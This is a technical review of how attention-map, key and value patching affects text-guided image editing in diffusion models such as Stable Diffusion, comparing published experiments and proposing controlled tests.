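The first version of Hertz and colleagues' paper offers only pictures as evidence. The revised version, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023, adds several automatic scores and a user study in which 32 people rated edited images from 1 to 5. The most informative comparison is with a baseline that uses the same seed but copies no maps. It starts with the source prompt and switches to the edited prompt after 20 per cent of the steps.

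| | Baseline (prompt switch) | Prompt-to-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Background and structure kept (1–5) | 3.38 | 4.64 |
| Match to the text (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.55 |
| Realism (1–5) | 4.11 | 4.42 |
| CLIP score, image against text (higher is better) | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| MS-SSIM, similarity to the source image (higher is closer) | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| LPIPS, perceptual distance from the source (lower is closer) | 0.35 | 0.22 |

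Prompt-to-Prompt stayed closer to the original and matched the new text at least as well. But the method had changed since the first version. For local edits, the program now averages the old word's maps and the new word's maps separately, and builds a mask from every position where either average exceeds 0.3. Outside the mask, it overwrites the edited latent with the source latent at every step. Hertz and colleagues credit the mask for the better backgrounds. They also allow self-attention maps to be copied in up to 20 per cent of the steps, where this helps. The later scores therefore measure the map patch combined with other changes, and the early pictures, which isolate the patch, don't measure its effect.

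### Photographs have no source run

The edits described so far start from an image that the model generated, so its seed, prompt and maps are available. A photograph has none of these. To edit one, a program must first find a noise array from which the model would produce the photograph (called inversion), and the user must supply a prompt that describes it.

The usual starting point is DDIM inversion, which Shuai, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, obtain by rearranging the sampling rule so that it runs from the image to the noise:

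ẑ₀ = (zₜ₋₁ − √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ₋₁

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · ẑ₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂

Reversing a sampling step exactly would require the noise prediction at zₜ, but zₜ is not yet known. The program uses the prediction at zₜ₋₁ instead, which introduces a small error at each step. *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that classifier-free guidance then amplifies these errors, so the reconstruction drifts away from the photograph. Hertz and colleagues had already found that weaker guidance improves reconstruction but limits large edits.

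Null-text inversion was the first widely used remedy. As *Improving Tuning-Free Real Image Editing with Proximal Guidance* (2023) describes it, the method runs DDIM inversion at a guidance scale of 1 and records the latent at each step. It then samples from the resulting noise at the full scale, often 7.5, and at each step adjusts the embedding of the empty prompt until the new latent is close to the recorded one. The model's weights and the prompt's embedding don't change, so Prompt-to-Prompt can run on top. But each step now has its own empty-prompt embedding, so the keys and values of the unconditional pass change during sampling.

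Adjusting these embeddings for every image takes time. Negative-prompt inversion avoids it by using the source prompt in place of the empty one:

ε̃ = ε(zₜ, C_src) + s · (ε(zₜ, C_edit) − ε(zₜ, C_src))

When C_edit equals C_src, the bracket is zero, so the guidance scale has no effect and the only reconstruction errors come from DDIM inversion. According to the comparison in *DIA* (2025), *Direct Inversion* (2023) instead measures the offset between the recorded and reconstructed latents and uses it to correct the source run, while leaving the edited run free to change.

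Inversion weakens the experimental comparison, a problem that does not arise with generated images. The donor maps come from a reconstruction of the photograph, so they are only as accurate as the inversion and the user's prompt. If the program corrects the source run but not the edited one, the runs differ in that correction as well as in the prompt and the patch. An experimenter would need to check what the edited run produces with the unchanged prompt and no patch before attributing a difference to the maps.

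### Map replacement in recent editors

Many later systems use Prompt-to-Prompt as a component. Hua and colleagues list several that adopt all or part of it, including Video-P2P, which applies the word swap to video. They add that such methods still struggle to edit several elements that must fit together.

Recent editors tend to replace maps for only a short time. SAGE, introduced in *Don't Forget your Inverse DDIM for Image Editing* (Gomez-Trenado, Mesejo and colleagues, 2025), records attention maps while it inverts the photograph. When the edit swaps a word, SAGE copies only that word's map column, during roughly the first 20 per cent of the steps. In the runs for its benchmark tables, it did this for 5 of the 50 steps. To preserve the photograph, SAGE relies mainly on nudging the latent so that the edited run's self-attention maps stay close to the recorded ones. *Exploring Multimodal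 Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) also limits map replacement to the first 20 per cent of steps, in models with joint attention.

Gomez-Trenado and colleagues tested how much map replacement contributes on PIE-Bench, which *Direct Inversion* introduced. PIE-Bench has 700 images in ten editing categories. Each image comes with a source prompt, a target prompt and a mask of the region to edit.

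| SAGE configuration | Structure distance (lower is better) | LPIPS, background (lower is better) | CLIP, edited region (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention guidance only | 15.7 | 42.0 | 22.0 |
| With map replacement | 14.7 | 49.5 | 21.9 |
| With map replacement and a mask | 11.0 | 39.6 | 22.0 |

The LPIPS figures are in thousandths. Replacing the maps improved the structure slightly and made the background worse. Adding the mask had a larger effect. The small improvement in structure doesn't show that maps have little influence on it, because the guidance had already fixed much of the layout before the replacement began, and the replacement lasted only a few steps. SAGE also replaces maps only for word swaps, so averaging over all ten categories dilutes the effect.

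Comparisons between complete editors reveal even less about the maps. Shuai and colleagues divide editing methods into an inversion part and an editing part, and on PIE-Bench the inversion part appears to account for much of the spread. Gomez-Trenado and colleagues report results for four methods that all edit by controlling cross-attention maps but differ in how they invert the photograph or guide the reconstruction:

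| Method | Structure distance | LPIPS, background | CLIP, edited region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null-text inversion | 13.4 | 60.7 | 21.9 |
| Negative-prompt inversion | 16.2 | 69.0 | 21.9 |
| Negative-prompt inversion with proximal guidance | 7.4 | 42.0 | 21.4 |
| Direct inversion | 11.7 | 54.6 | 22.1 |

The structure distance more than doubles from the best method to the worst, while the CLIP score of the edited region varies by only 0.7. SAGE reached 11.0, 39.6 and 22.0 on the same measures. It took 12.6 seconds per image (in half precision), compared with 115.3 for null-text inversion. People preferred SAGE's results overall, but chose them over those of direct inversion in only 52.7 per cent of comparisons. When judging the match to the prompt on one of the two datasets, they chose SAGE in 46.5 per cent of cases.

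Average background scores can also understate the differences between editors. *Attention-Scoped Guidance* (2026) uses PIE-Bench++, a version of the benchmark with revised prompts and annotations, and notes that an edit whose mask covers the whole image leaves no background to compare. The evaluation software then returns its maximum PSNR (a measure of pixel-level similarity), which is 100 decibels. Only 171 local edits distinguish editors on this score. If the other 529 all score the maximum, an editor that gains 1 decibel on the local edits gains an average of only 0.24 decibels across all 700.

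Some of the newest systems don't replace attention maps. *Attention-Scoped Guidance* uses attention maps to set where guidance should be strong in the image. *Refinement Is Inherently Editable* (2026) describes ChordEdit, which treats editing as a single large move between the image distributions of the two prompts. *PreciseEdit* (2026), another one-step editor, still reports its results on PIE-Bench. One-step editors have no early steps to patch separately from late ones, so they have no direct counterpart to the cut-off that made word swaps work.

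### From a good edit to a causal claim

Someone editing a picture wants the new content, the old surroundings and a realistic result, and may combine any tools that help, while an experimenter wants to know what one of those tools did. The car that came out as a bicycle is a failed edit, but it is one of the most informative pictures in the paper for an experimenter, because the copied maps overrode the noun in the prompt.

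Tuning the settings for each image is reasonable when the goal is a good picture. Gomez-Trenado and colleagues name sensitivity to settings as the main limitation of their editor, and adjusting them for each image improves quality. But if an experimenter chooses τ after looking at the images, that choice can create the effect being tested, because some cut-off will often give an image with the old layout and the new object.

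The 2022 demonstrations support a few causal conclusions. The two rows of cakes share seeds and prompts and differ only in the patch, so in those examples copying the maps caused the old layout to persist. The pasta cake shows that new values can change what an object is made of while the old maps are in place. The bicycle shows that copying the maps at all steps can override the object named in the prompt.

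These conclusions are based on selected pictures, which show that such effects occur but not how often. Patching every layer at once also can't show which layers matter. The cake images don't show whether the layout came from the source prompt's keys or the source image's queries.

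## Do attention maps carry only location?

When Hertz and colleagues copied the attention maps from a picture of a bicycle at every step, the model drew a bicycle even though the prompt asked for a car. This is hard to explain if a map only determines where each word acts, which is roughly the view of Bae and colleagues. They say that the map allocates attention over the image and that its computation is "entirely independent of the semantic content being transmitted". *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly describes a word's map as a heatmap of where the model directs attention for that word, though not an exact mask of the object. *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a map also holds features of the word itself, such as the colour or the kind of animal, and that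 copying it can therefore block an edit.

The independence that Bae and colleagues describe is a property of the formula, so maps may still differ systematically from word to word. Someone might even be able to identify a word from its map although the model never uses that information. Liu and colleagues therefore needed both to train classifiers to find out what information a map contains and to copy maps between runs to find out how it affects the image.

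### Reading a word off its map

For the classifiers, Liu and colleagues generated images from prompts such as "a red car" and "a sheep standing in the park". They used ten colours and ten animals, with 200 seeds for each word. They saved the colour or animal word's map at each of Stable Diffusion's 16 cross-attention layers, averaged over the denoising steps, and trained a small two-layer neural network to predict the word from its map. They did the same with self-attention maps, which show how strongly image positions draw on one another. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

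| Layer | "sheep", cross-attention | "orange", cross-attention | "red", cross-attention | "sheep", self-attention | "orange", self-attention | "red", self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
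| 14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Mean of these seven | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Mean of all 16 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

Averaged over all words and layers, accuracy is about 0.94 for animals and 0.86 for colours from cross-attention maps, compared with 0.40 and 0.13 from self-attention maps. The zeros for "orange" mean that the classifier almost never guessed orange, which doesn't show that self-attention maps contain no trace of the colour. After resizing, a large self-attention map still has 65,536 entries, against at most 4,096 for one word's cross-attention map, and a small classifier with 2,000 examples may fail to learn from so many numbers.

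The colour results also carry over at least partly to new prompts. Accuracy stayed at about 0.8 with twelve more complicated templates, such as "a photo of a red car and a dog". When Liu and colleagues trained the classifier on cars and tested it on a hundred everyday objects, it still identified the colour correctly about half the time, so it had not just memorised how cars look.

### Why maps differ between words

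Animals differ in shape, and their maps follow that shape. Tang and colleagues used cross-attention maps to outline the objects that nouns refer to, and the outlines overlapped the reference regions by an average of 58.8 to 64.8 per cent (the shared area divided by the combined area). A classifier can presumably recognise a giraffe from its neck, so we would expect high accuracy on animals if maps held only location, in enough detail.

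Shape is a weaker explanation for colour, since a red car and a blue car can have the same outline. In "a red car", the token "a" comes before the colour, so under CLIP's causal mask its vector and key are the same for every colour. Its attention map can change only because the image's queries change or because the colour word takes a different share of the softmax. The classifier did little better than guessing from this map, with an average accuracy of 0.12.

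The token "car" comes after the colour and can absorb it from the text encoder. Its map gave an average accuracy of 0.32, ranging from 0.09 for blue to 0.80 for orange. The accuracy for orange is a multiple of one fifth in every layer, which suggests that the test included only five orange cars, so the 0.80 is unreliable. Even so, the difference between "a" and "car" suggests that the colour information in these maps comes mainly from the keys and not from the picture.

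A key can identify a colour word without adding any colour to the image. In the earlier "a blue bird" example, "blue" has a score of 1.5 and a weight of 0.027. If "red" replaced it and scored 1 at the same position, its weight would be 0.017. If the gap is similar at every position, the two words have maps of the same shape but different strength, and a classifier can learn that the fainter one belongs to "red". The cross-attention layer still needs the value vector of "red" to make anything in the image red.

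The information in an attention map can also come from the picture. *Face Time Traveller* (Kar, Ghadiya et al., 2026) later repeated the test on portraits generated from prompts such as "Photo of a 70 years old man", with five ages from 2 to 70. A classifier identified the age from the map of the word "Photo" with an accuracy of 0.62 to 0.87, depending on the age, about as well as from the maps of the age itself (0.59 to 0.81). Kar and colleagues conclude that "Photo" carries information about the face. But "Photo" is the first word of the prompt, so with CLIP's encoder its key is identical at every age. Its map must have changed because a toddler's face produces different queries from an old man's, or because other words competed differently for attention. The classifier was therefore detecting differences in the picture, which don't show what "Photo" contributes.

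### Copying maps between runs

A classifier's high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information the classifier finds. Liu and colleagues tested whether it does by copying the old word's cross-attention map into the run with the new word. They tried to turn a dog into a rabbit and a black car into a coral one. Copying the map at all layers gave the worst results. The dog did not fully become a rabbit, and the car did not turn coral. Both edits worked when they left the cross-attention maps alone. Copying the maps of unchanged words could also make an edit fail. They conclude that replacing cross-attention maps is "optional" in image editing and can do harm.

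By contrast, copying self-attention maps at all layers preserved the source image's structure but prevented the edit, while copying none gave the same picture as the new prompt alone. The best compromise was to copy them at layers 4 to 14. According to the layer list in *Stable Diffusion v1, v2 の Attention について*, a short Japanese note on the model, all of these layers except layer 14 work below the full resolution of 64 × 64 positions.

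Another experiment complicates the explanation. Liu and colleagues changed "a blue car" to "a brown car". When they copied only the cross-attention maps, the car turned brown but lost its original structure. It stayed blue when they also copied the self-attention maps, particularly at all layers. If colour information in the cross-attention maps were enough to block the edit, the car should have stayed blue in both cases.

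A dog-to-leopard edit supports the same conclusion. Copying only the self-attention maps, at all layers and for 90 per cent of the steps, gave an image that closely matched the original. Yet the classifier had recognised animals less often from self-attention maps (0.40) than from cross-attention maps (0.94). A classifier's accuracy on a type of map therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how copying that map will affect the image.

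*Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (2024) reports a similar trade-off on a set of colour edits, where copying self-attention maps for a larger share of the run preserved more of the structure but weakened the match to the new prompt. It is unclear why copying both kinds of map would keep a car blue, since neither contains the source run's values. Liu and colleagues' evidence on this also consists of a few pictures, which conflict. When only cross-attention maps were copied, the edit failed on the black car but worked on the blue one.

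### Free-Prompt-Editing against Prompt-to-Prompt

Liu and colleagues used these findings to build an editor called Free-Prompt-Editing. At each step, it processes the source and edited images in parallel and copies the self-attention maps of layers 4 to 14 from the source to the edited image. It doesn't change the cross-attention maps, so there is no need to match words between two prompts. For a photograph, it doesn't need a source prompt.

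Liu and colleagues compared it with Prompt-to-Prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the CLIP score and directional similarity, a related measure of whether the image changed in the same direction as the text. Higher scores are better on both measures.

| Edits | Pairs | CLIP score, Prompt-to-Prompt | CLIP score, Free-Prompt-Editing | Directional similarity, Prompt-to-Prompt | Directional similarity, Free-Prompt-Editing |
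|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of generated cars | 756 | 25.96 | 26.02 | 0.2451 | 0.2659 |
| Colour of photographed cars | 3,321 | 24.64 | 24.85 | 0.2288 | 0.2605 |
| Category, generated images | 1,182 | 27.42 | 27.80 | 0.2401 | 0.2560 |
| Category, photographs | 1,092 | 26.17 | 26.35 | 0.2426 | 0.2468 |

Free-Prompt-Editing has the best result in every row, and it also scored higher than Prompt-to-Prompt on two further benchmarks. The margins in CLIP score are small. On generated images, the two methods take about the same time (6.3 and 6.4 seconds). On photographs, Free-Prompt-Editing takes 10.75 seconds and Prompt-to-Prompt takes 55.32, but there Prompt-to-Prompt ran with null-text inversion, which is itself slow.

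These results make Free-Prompt-Editing a reasonable choice of editor, but they are weak evidence about what cross-attention maps contain, because the two methods differ in more than whether they copy those maps. They also copy different self-attention maps and, on photographs, use different inversion methods.

An independent comparison is less favourable to Liu and colleagues' explanation. In *ColorEdit*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2024) had ten people rate 100 colour edits from 0 to 5. For how well the colour changed, Prompt-to-Prompt scored 1.52, Free-Prompt-Editing scored 1.34, and Yin and colleagues' own editor, which alters the values and the starting latent, scored 4.64. Yin and colleagues accept the idea that the old colour in an object's map conflicts with the new one. But Free-Prompt-Editing doesn't copy cross-attention maps, so a conflict with a copied map can't explain its failures.

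Editing age gave a result closer to what Liu and colleagues would expect. Kar and colleagues used several methods to age young faces to 60, then estimated the ages in the results with software. The estimates averaged 65.1 years for real target photographs, 68.5 for Free-Prompt-Editing, 57.3 for Prompt-to-Prompt and 57.2 for MasaCtrl. Prompt-to-Prompt fell well short of the real photographs, but so did MasaCtrl, which works through self-attention. Kar and colleagues also repeated the classifier test, but their own method still copies cross-attention maps in the early steps and switches to self-attention maps later.

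Other recent work is similarly mixed. *MedEBench* (2025), a benchmark for editing medical images, cites Liu and colleagues for the claim that cross-attention encodes categories, but uses the maps only to check whether the model attends to the right part of the body. *Detail++* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) holds the layout fixed with shared self-attention maps and uses cross-attention maps to locate each object. But Hua and colleagues call control of cross-attention maps the most effective approach to detailed editing, which is hard to reconcile with calling it "optional".

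### Where the old appearance could come from

If a copied map doesn't contain the old colour, something else must explain why the black car failed to turn coral. It may be that the new word gets too little weight. The patch gives "coral" the weights that "black" had in the source run, and if those were low, the value of "coral" has little effect anywhere in the image.

The formula for the layer's output supports this reading. The "coral" prompt supplies no value for "black", so a patched layer can't directly write black into the image. It can fail to write coral, in which case the seed and the rest of the network determine the car's colour. Later layers might respond to an unusual mixture of values by drawing a black car, but nobody has shown that they do.

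Later editing work supports the view that the size of the attention weights matters. In examples from *Tuning-Free Image Editing with Fidelity and Editability via Unified Latent Diffusion Model* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), edits succeeded when the new word's map was strong and centred on the right region, and failed when the weights were low or spread to other regions. *FlashEdit* (2025) restricts the softmax in the edited region to ten tokens, so that a word such as "green" shares attention there with fewer tokens.

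*Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing* (2024) focuses on the text embedding, where one object's attributes can leak into another object's vectors. To address this, it uses a single attention map for the whole image but multiplies it by different values in different regions. This design treats the map as controlling where information goes and the values as controlling appearance.

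When a photograph is edited, its old appearance may already be in the starting latent, which is made by inverting the photograph. This could explain why Liu and colleagues found that Prompt-to-Prompt tended to leave photographed white cars white. *Source Prompt Disentangled Inversion for Boosting Image Editability with Diffusion Models* (2024) finds that inverted latents retain information from the source prompt, which makes edits less faithful and less flexible. *There and Back Again* (2024) finds that they differ from true Gaussian noise, most of all where the photograph is smooth, and that this harms editing. Cars may be especially affected because their bodywork is mostly smooth.

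There is some direct evidence that a starting latent can influence colour. Yin and colleagues mixed 10 per cent of a reference picture's latent into the region of the object, which reduced one measure of colour error slightly, from 57.4 to 56.7. But the latent can't be the whole explanation for the white cars, because Free-Prompt-Editing also starts from an inverted latent, and Liu and colleagues show that it makes successful edits with null-text inversion too. If the picture of the dog was generated from fresh noise, an inverted latent can't explain the failure to turn it into a rabbit either.

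### An experiment to decide between the readings

To separate strength from spatial pattern, an experimenter can split the map of the colour word into two factors. At one head, layer and step, let wⱼ be the total weight of token j over all image positions, and pᵢⱼ the share of that total at position i:

wⱼ = Σᵢ Mᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ / wⱼ

The map is then wⱼ · pᵢⱼ. With w′ and p′ for the donor run, two hybrids become possible:

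- donor pattern with recipient strength: M̂ᵢⱼ = wⱼ · p′ᵢⱼ
- recipient pattern with donor strength: M̂ᵢⱼ = w′ⱼ · pᵢⱼ

In each row, the program rescales the other tokens' weights so that the sum stays at 1.

The recipient prompt would be "a coral car" and the donors "a black car", "a blue car" and "a white car", all started from the same fresh noise. An additional run with "a car" would show which colour the seed produces by default. If low weight is the problem, the hybrid with the donor's strength should reproduce the failure, and the one with the donor's pattern should give a coral car. The failed cars should also look like the default car, whichever donor supplied the map. If maps carry colour as Liu and colleagues propose, the car should instead move towards each donor's colour, becoming darker with the black donor and bluer with the blue one.

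Each condition needs to be run with and without copied self-attention maps, because the blue car stayed blue only when both cross-attention and self-attention maps were copied. For photographs, the experimenter would repeat the comparison starting from inverted latents. A difference that appears only in those runs would suggest that the inverted latent is responsible.

The classifier test could use the same split. If accuracy on colours falls to one in ten when the classifier is given only p, but stays high when it is given only w, then the classifier was using strength to distinguish the words.

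Animals need a different control because their outlines differ. The experimenter could replace the dog's map with a smooth blob that has the same centre, area and total weight. If the blob produces a normal rabbit where the dog had been, but the original map produces a rabbit that looks like a dog, the outline caused the resemblance. A tiger and a leopard make a harder test because they have similar outlines but different coats. If tiger maps put stripes on a leopard even after the experimenter blurs away detail finer than the outline, the maps carry more than location.

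## Do keys or values carry more of the prompt's effect?

Values seem to matter more than keys for what an image shows, although the only experiment that compares them directly covers a special case. In that experiment, Yi and colleagues fed the end tokens of another prompt into only the keys or only the values of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Other researchers have kept the keys or maps roughly constant and changed the values, usually to correct colours or to teach a model a new object. Most of their results also suggest that values matter more, but few of these studies test keys and values on equal terms.

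### Swapping the end tokens

Stable Diffusion 1.5 pads prompts with extra end tokens. For "a blue bird", [SOS] and the three words fill four positions, and end tokens fill the other 73. In the swap described earlier, Yi and colleagues replaced all of prompt A's end tokens with prompt B's. They report 1,000 pairs of prompts in their introduction but 3,000 in their description of the experiment, of which 2,000 follow the template "a {attribute} {noun}" and 1,000 are more complex sentences.

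The image usually showed prompt B's object, often with prompt A's colour or texture. When "a brown chair" received the end tokens of "a blue bird", the model drew a bird that kept some of the brown. To explain this, Yi and colleagues looked at the attention maps of prompt A's words, which took on the shape of prompt B's object after the end tokens were swapped. A word like "brown" can still add its colour inside that shape, but "chair" would need a different shape.

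They also replaced each group of tokens in turn with zero vectors. When they replaced only the words, the images still matched the prompt fairly well, with a CLIP score of 0.300 compared with 0.311 for the intact prompt. The score fell to 0.241 when they replaced only the end tokens.

This advantage may arise partly because a short prompt has far more end tokens than words. When Yi and colleagues repeated the words of a prompt ("a yellow cat a yellow cat…") to leave less room for end tokens, the images moved back towards the prompt that supplied the words. This test adds words as well as removing end tokens, so it doesn't separate the two effects. It also suggested that the first few end tokens have more influence than later ones.

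### Keys only, values only

The full swap changes keys and values together. In an appendix, Yi and colleagues computed only the keys, or only the values, from prompt B's end tokens and took everything else from prompt A. They scored each image against both prompts with three automatic measures. The CLIP score compares image and text features, BLIP-VQA uses a question-answering model to check whether the objects and attributes are present, and MiniGPT4-CoT uses a vision-language model to describe the image and rate the match.

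| Measure | Compared with | Keys swapped | Values swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | Prompt A (words) | 0.3132 | 0.2538 | 0.2363 |
| CLIP score | Prompt B (end tokens) | 0.1875 | 0.2628 | 0.2758 |
| BLIP-VQA | Prompt A (words) | 0.7127 | 0.3724 | 0.3325 |
| BLIP-VQA | Prompt B (end tokens) | 0.2379 | 0.3984 | 0.4441 |
| MiniGPT4-CoT | Prompt A (words) | 0.8025 | 0.6749 | 0.6473 |
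| MiniGPT4-CoT | Prompt B (end tokens) | 0.6215 | 0.7071 | 0.7213 |

After swapping the keys alone, the images still clearly matched prompt A. After swapping the values alone, they matched prompt B slightly better than prompt A on all three measures. Swapping the keys after the values raised the CLIP score for prompt B by 0.013, while swapping the values after the keys raised it by 0.088, almost seven times as much.

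The key swap may still have had some effect. Yi and colleagues report a BLIP-VQA score of 0.90 for unpatched images on their full set of prompts, while images with swapped keys scored 0.71 against prompt A. But the two scores come from different sets of prompts, and on MiniGPT4-CoT the images with swapped keys scored higher than the unpatched ones. The table has no unpatched condition for the same pairs, so we can't say how much effect swapping only the keys had or how strongly keys and values interact.

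All three measures score what the picture contains, so they might barely change if new keys moved the bird from the left of the image to the right or made it larger. This favours values in the comparison, because a key swap leaves all of prompt A's values in place. Prompt B's keys can change how much of each value vector reaches each position, but they can't supply a value for "chair" if prompt A never mentions one.

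### Is the start token the reason?

Yi and colleagues suggest that keys matter less because the [SOS] token takes over 90% of the attention. The keys of the end tokens can alter only the small remaining weights, while the values of those tokens add features directly to the image.

However, the same small weights also multiply the values. By the formulas given earlier, the effects of a small key change and a value change are both proportional to the token's weight. A dominant start token can therefore make the end tokens weak overall, but it doesn't by itself make their keys weaker than their values.

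A more likely reason is that the end tokens of one prompt resemble one another. They all encode the same words, so their values may be similar, and moving weight from one end token to another would then hardly change the output. Replacing the values changes what every end token contributes. The missing content of prompt B, described above, would also keep B's score low after a key swap, regardless of the weight on [SOS].

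As further support, Yi and colleagues measured how much the maps changed when they swapped the keys. They treated each row of a map as a probability distribution and computed the KL divergence between the rows before and after:

KL(M ‖ M*) = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ · log(Mᵢⱼ / M*ᵢⱼ)

They averaged this over positions and layers and compared it with the divergence between the map and a uniform distribution. By that comparison, the swap changed the maps little, which they again attributed to the weight of [SOS].

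By this standard, the divergence can look small even when the weights on the word and end tokens change a lot. Suppose that, at one position, the original map gives 0.9 to [SOS], 0.09 to "bird" and 0.01 to an end token, and the patched map swaps the last two weights. Those two tokens carry all the meaning, yet the divergence is only 0.18. The divergence from a uniform distribution over 77 tokens is 3.99, about 23 times as large. If we leave out [SOS] and rescale the other weights to sum to 1, the divergence for the same swap is 1.76.

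The share of attention that [SOS] receives may also vary between models. *Guidance Ends When Reading Ends* (2026) reports that prompt tokens in SDXL receive 0.77 to 0.80 of the attention in each row, and describes the end and padding tokens as an attention sink, which absorbs spare weight. If the prompt tokens include [SOS], it could still dominate. If they don't, words receive far more attention in SDXL than in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Yi and colleagues' explanation would not apply to SDXL.

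### Other encoders use their padding differently

It is also unclear whether the positions after the prompt matter as much in other models. *Padding Tone* (2025) tests this in six of them. The researchers first encoded a text of only padding to get "clean" padding vectors, which contain no information from any prompt. They then replaced the vectors for either the prompt's words or its padding with clean ones and generated images from the mixture. In a U-Net, this patches both the keys and the values. They used 500 prompts with ten seeds each.

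The results below give the distance (KID, a relative of FID) from the images that the full prompt produces, so lower is closer.

| Model | Text encoder during training | Only the words kept | Only the padding kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| FLUX | frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM (Rombach and colleagues' 2021 model) | trained | 0.88 | 4.53 |
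| LLaMA-UNet | adapted | 7.37 | 0.48 |

Cleaning the padding made almost no difference in the three models with a frozen encoder. SDXL, which also has a frozen encoder, did not use its padding either. In LLaMA-UNet, which adapts a language model to feed a U-Net, the padding alone gave images closer to the normal ones than the words alone did. The padding just after the prompt mattered most. Images made from the first fifth of the padding had a CLIP score of 0.30, compared with 0.23 for the second fifth and 0.17 for the third.

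*Padding Tone* suggests that training explains the difference, because an encoder can learn to store useful information in the padding only if it is trained with the image model rather than frozen. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX can still write information into the padding as the image forms, because they use joint attention.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 responds strongly to swapped end tokens even though its encoder is also frozen. This looks like an exception, but the two experiments may have tested different tokens. Yi and colleagues replaced the real end token and all the copies after it, whereas *Padding Tone* treats the end token of CLIP models as a special case. In SDXL, the end token had substantial attention weight on the main parts of the image, while the padding did not.

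A test by Feng, He and colleagues (2022), in *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*, supports this reading. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, image quality stayed about the same when they kept the words and only the nearest padding vector, which is presumably the end token itself. Quality clearly fell when they removed that vector too. It was worst when they kept only that vector, but the images still kept their general layout and meaning. The first end token may therefore hold most of the information, and the copies may add little unless an experimenter fills them with a different prompt.

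None of these padding experiments tests keys and values separately. But they limit how far Yi and colleagues' result generalises, because a model that ignores its padding tokens would not respond to new values at those tokens.

### New values for ordinary words

Patashnik and colleagues come closer to testing ordinary words. Besides the example in which puppies became flowers, they started generating an image of balls on a street, then computed the values from a prompt that named pyramids or mugs and kept the original keys. The model drew the new objects in the layout of the balls, so changing the values was enough to change the object and its shape in these examples. But the values came from the whole altered prompt, including its end tokens, so the examples don't show how much the noun itself contributed.

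Feng and colleagues changed the values of the words, but not the padding, to stop colours from spreading between objects. Stable Diffusion often draws yellow bananas for "a yellow apple and red bananas". They suspected the text encoder was the cause, because CLIP's causal mask lets the vector for "bananas" pick up information from "yellow".

To test this, they generated "a red apple" but took the vectors for its words from the longer prompt "a green bag and a red apple". With the same starting noise, the image gained a large solid green region. The words were the same in both cases, so the green must have come from the context that the encoder had mixed into their vectors. This experiment patches both the keys and the values of ordinary words, so it again doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

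Their method, structured diffusion guidance, changes the values only. A parser finds the noun phrases in the prompt, such as "a yellow apple" and "red bananas". The encoder processes each phrase separately, so "bananas" no longer sees "yellow". The program then puts the vectors of each phrase back at their original positions in the full text embedding, which gives one altered embedding per phrase. The maps come from the keys of the full prompt, and with k phrases the layer's output is

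(MV_p + MV₁ + … + MV_k) / (k + 1)

where V_p holds the values of the full prompt and V₁ to V_k those of the altered embeddings. Since every term has the same M, this equals M multiplied by the average of the values. The method is therefore a value patch with averaged values.

The averaging makes it a weak one. A word that belongs to only one phrase has its new value in one of the k + 1 terms and its old value in all the others. With two phrases, as in the apple and banana prompt, the new value makes up a third of the average. This may be why Feng and colleagues found that many of their images looked very similar to those of ordinary Stable Diffusion.

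Feng and colleagues asked people to compare 1,500 pairs of images for prompts with at least two colour words, with both images in a pair made from the same seed. People said structured guidance matched the text better in 42.2 per cent of cases and ordinary Stable Diffusion did in 35.6 per cent, and called the rest ties. The researchers had first discarded the most similar 20 per cent of pairs. If those had all counted as ties, the lead would have been about 5.3 percentage points instead of 6.6.

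For 500 simpler prompts of the form "a red apple and a yellow banana", the results were as follows:

| Share of images (per cent) | Stable Diffusion | Structured guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Both objects present, human judges | 34.5 | 38.0 |
| Both objects with the right colours, human judges | 19.2 | 22.7 |
| Both objects present, automatic detector | 31.0 | 31.2 |

The share of images with the right colours rose by 3.5 points, as did the share with both objects. Among images that had both objects, the share with the right colours rose only from 56 to 60 per cent. Much of the gain therefore came from objects that would otherwise have been missing, which is surprising if values only determine what objects look like. The gain hardly showed in the detector's results, but these also differed from the human judgements on more than half of the images.

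These results may not isolate the values either. For prompts that join two objects with "and", Feng and colleagues also devised a variant that computes separate keys and maps for each phrase. In their example, the extra keys produced an attention map with the right shape for a sheep that had been missing. If that generalises, keys can determine whether an object appears.

The maps could still change in the main version, because patching values at one layer can affect later maps. Feng and colleagues show that the maps stayed similar in one example. In another, the maps for "green" and "clock" settled into the right places sooner than in the ordinary run.

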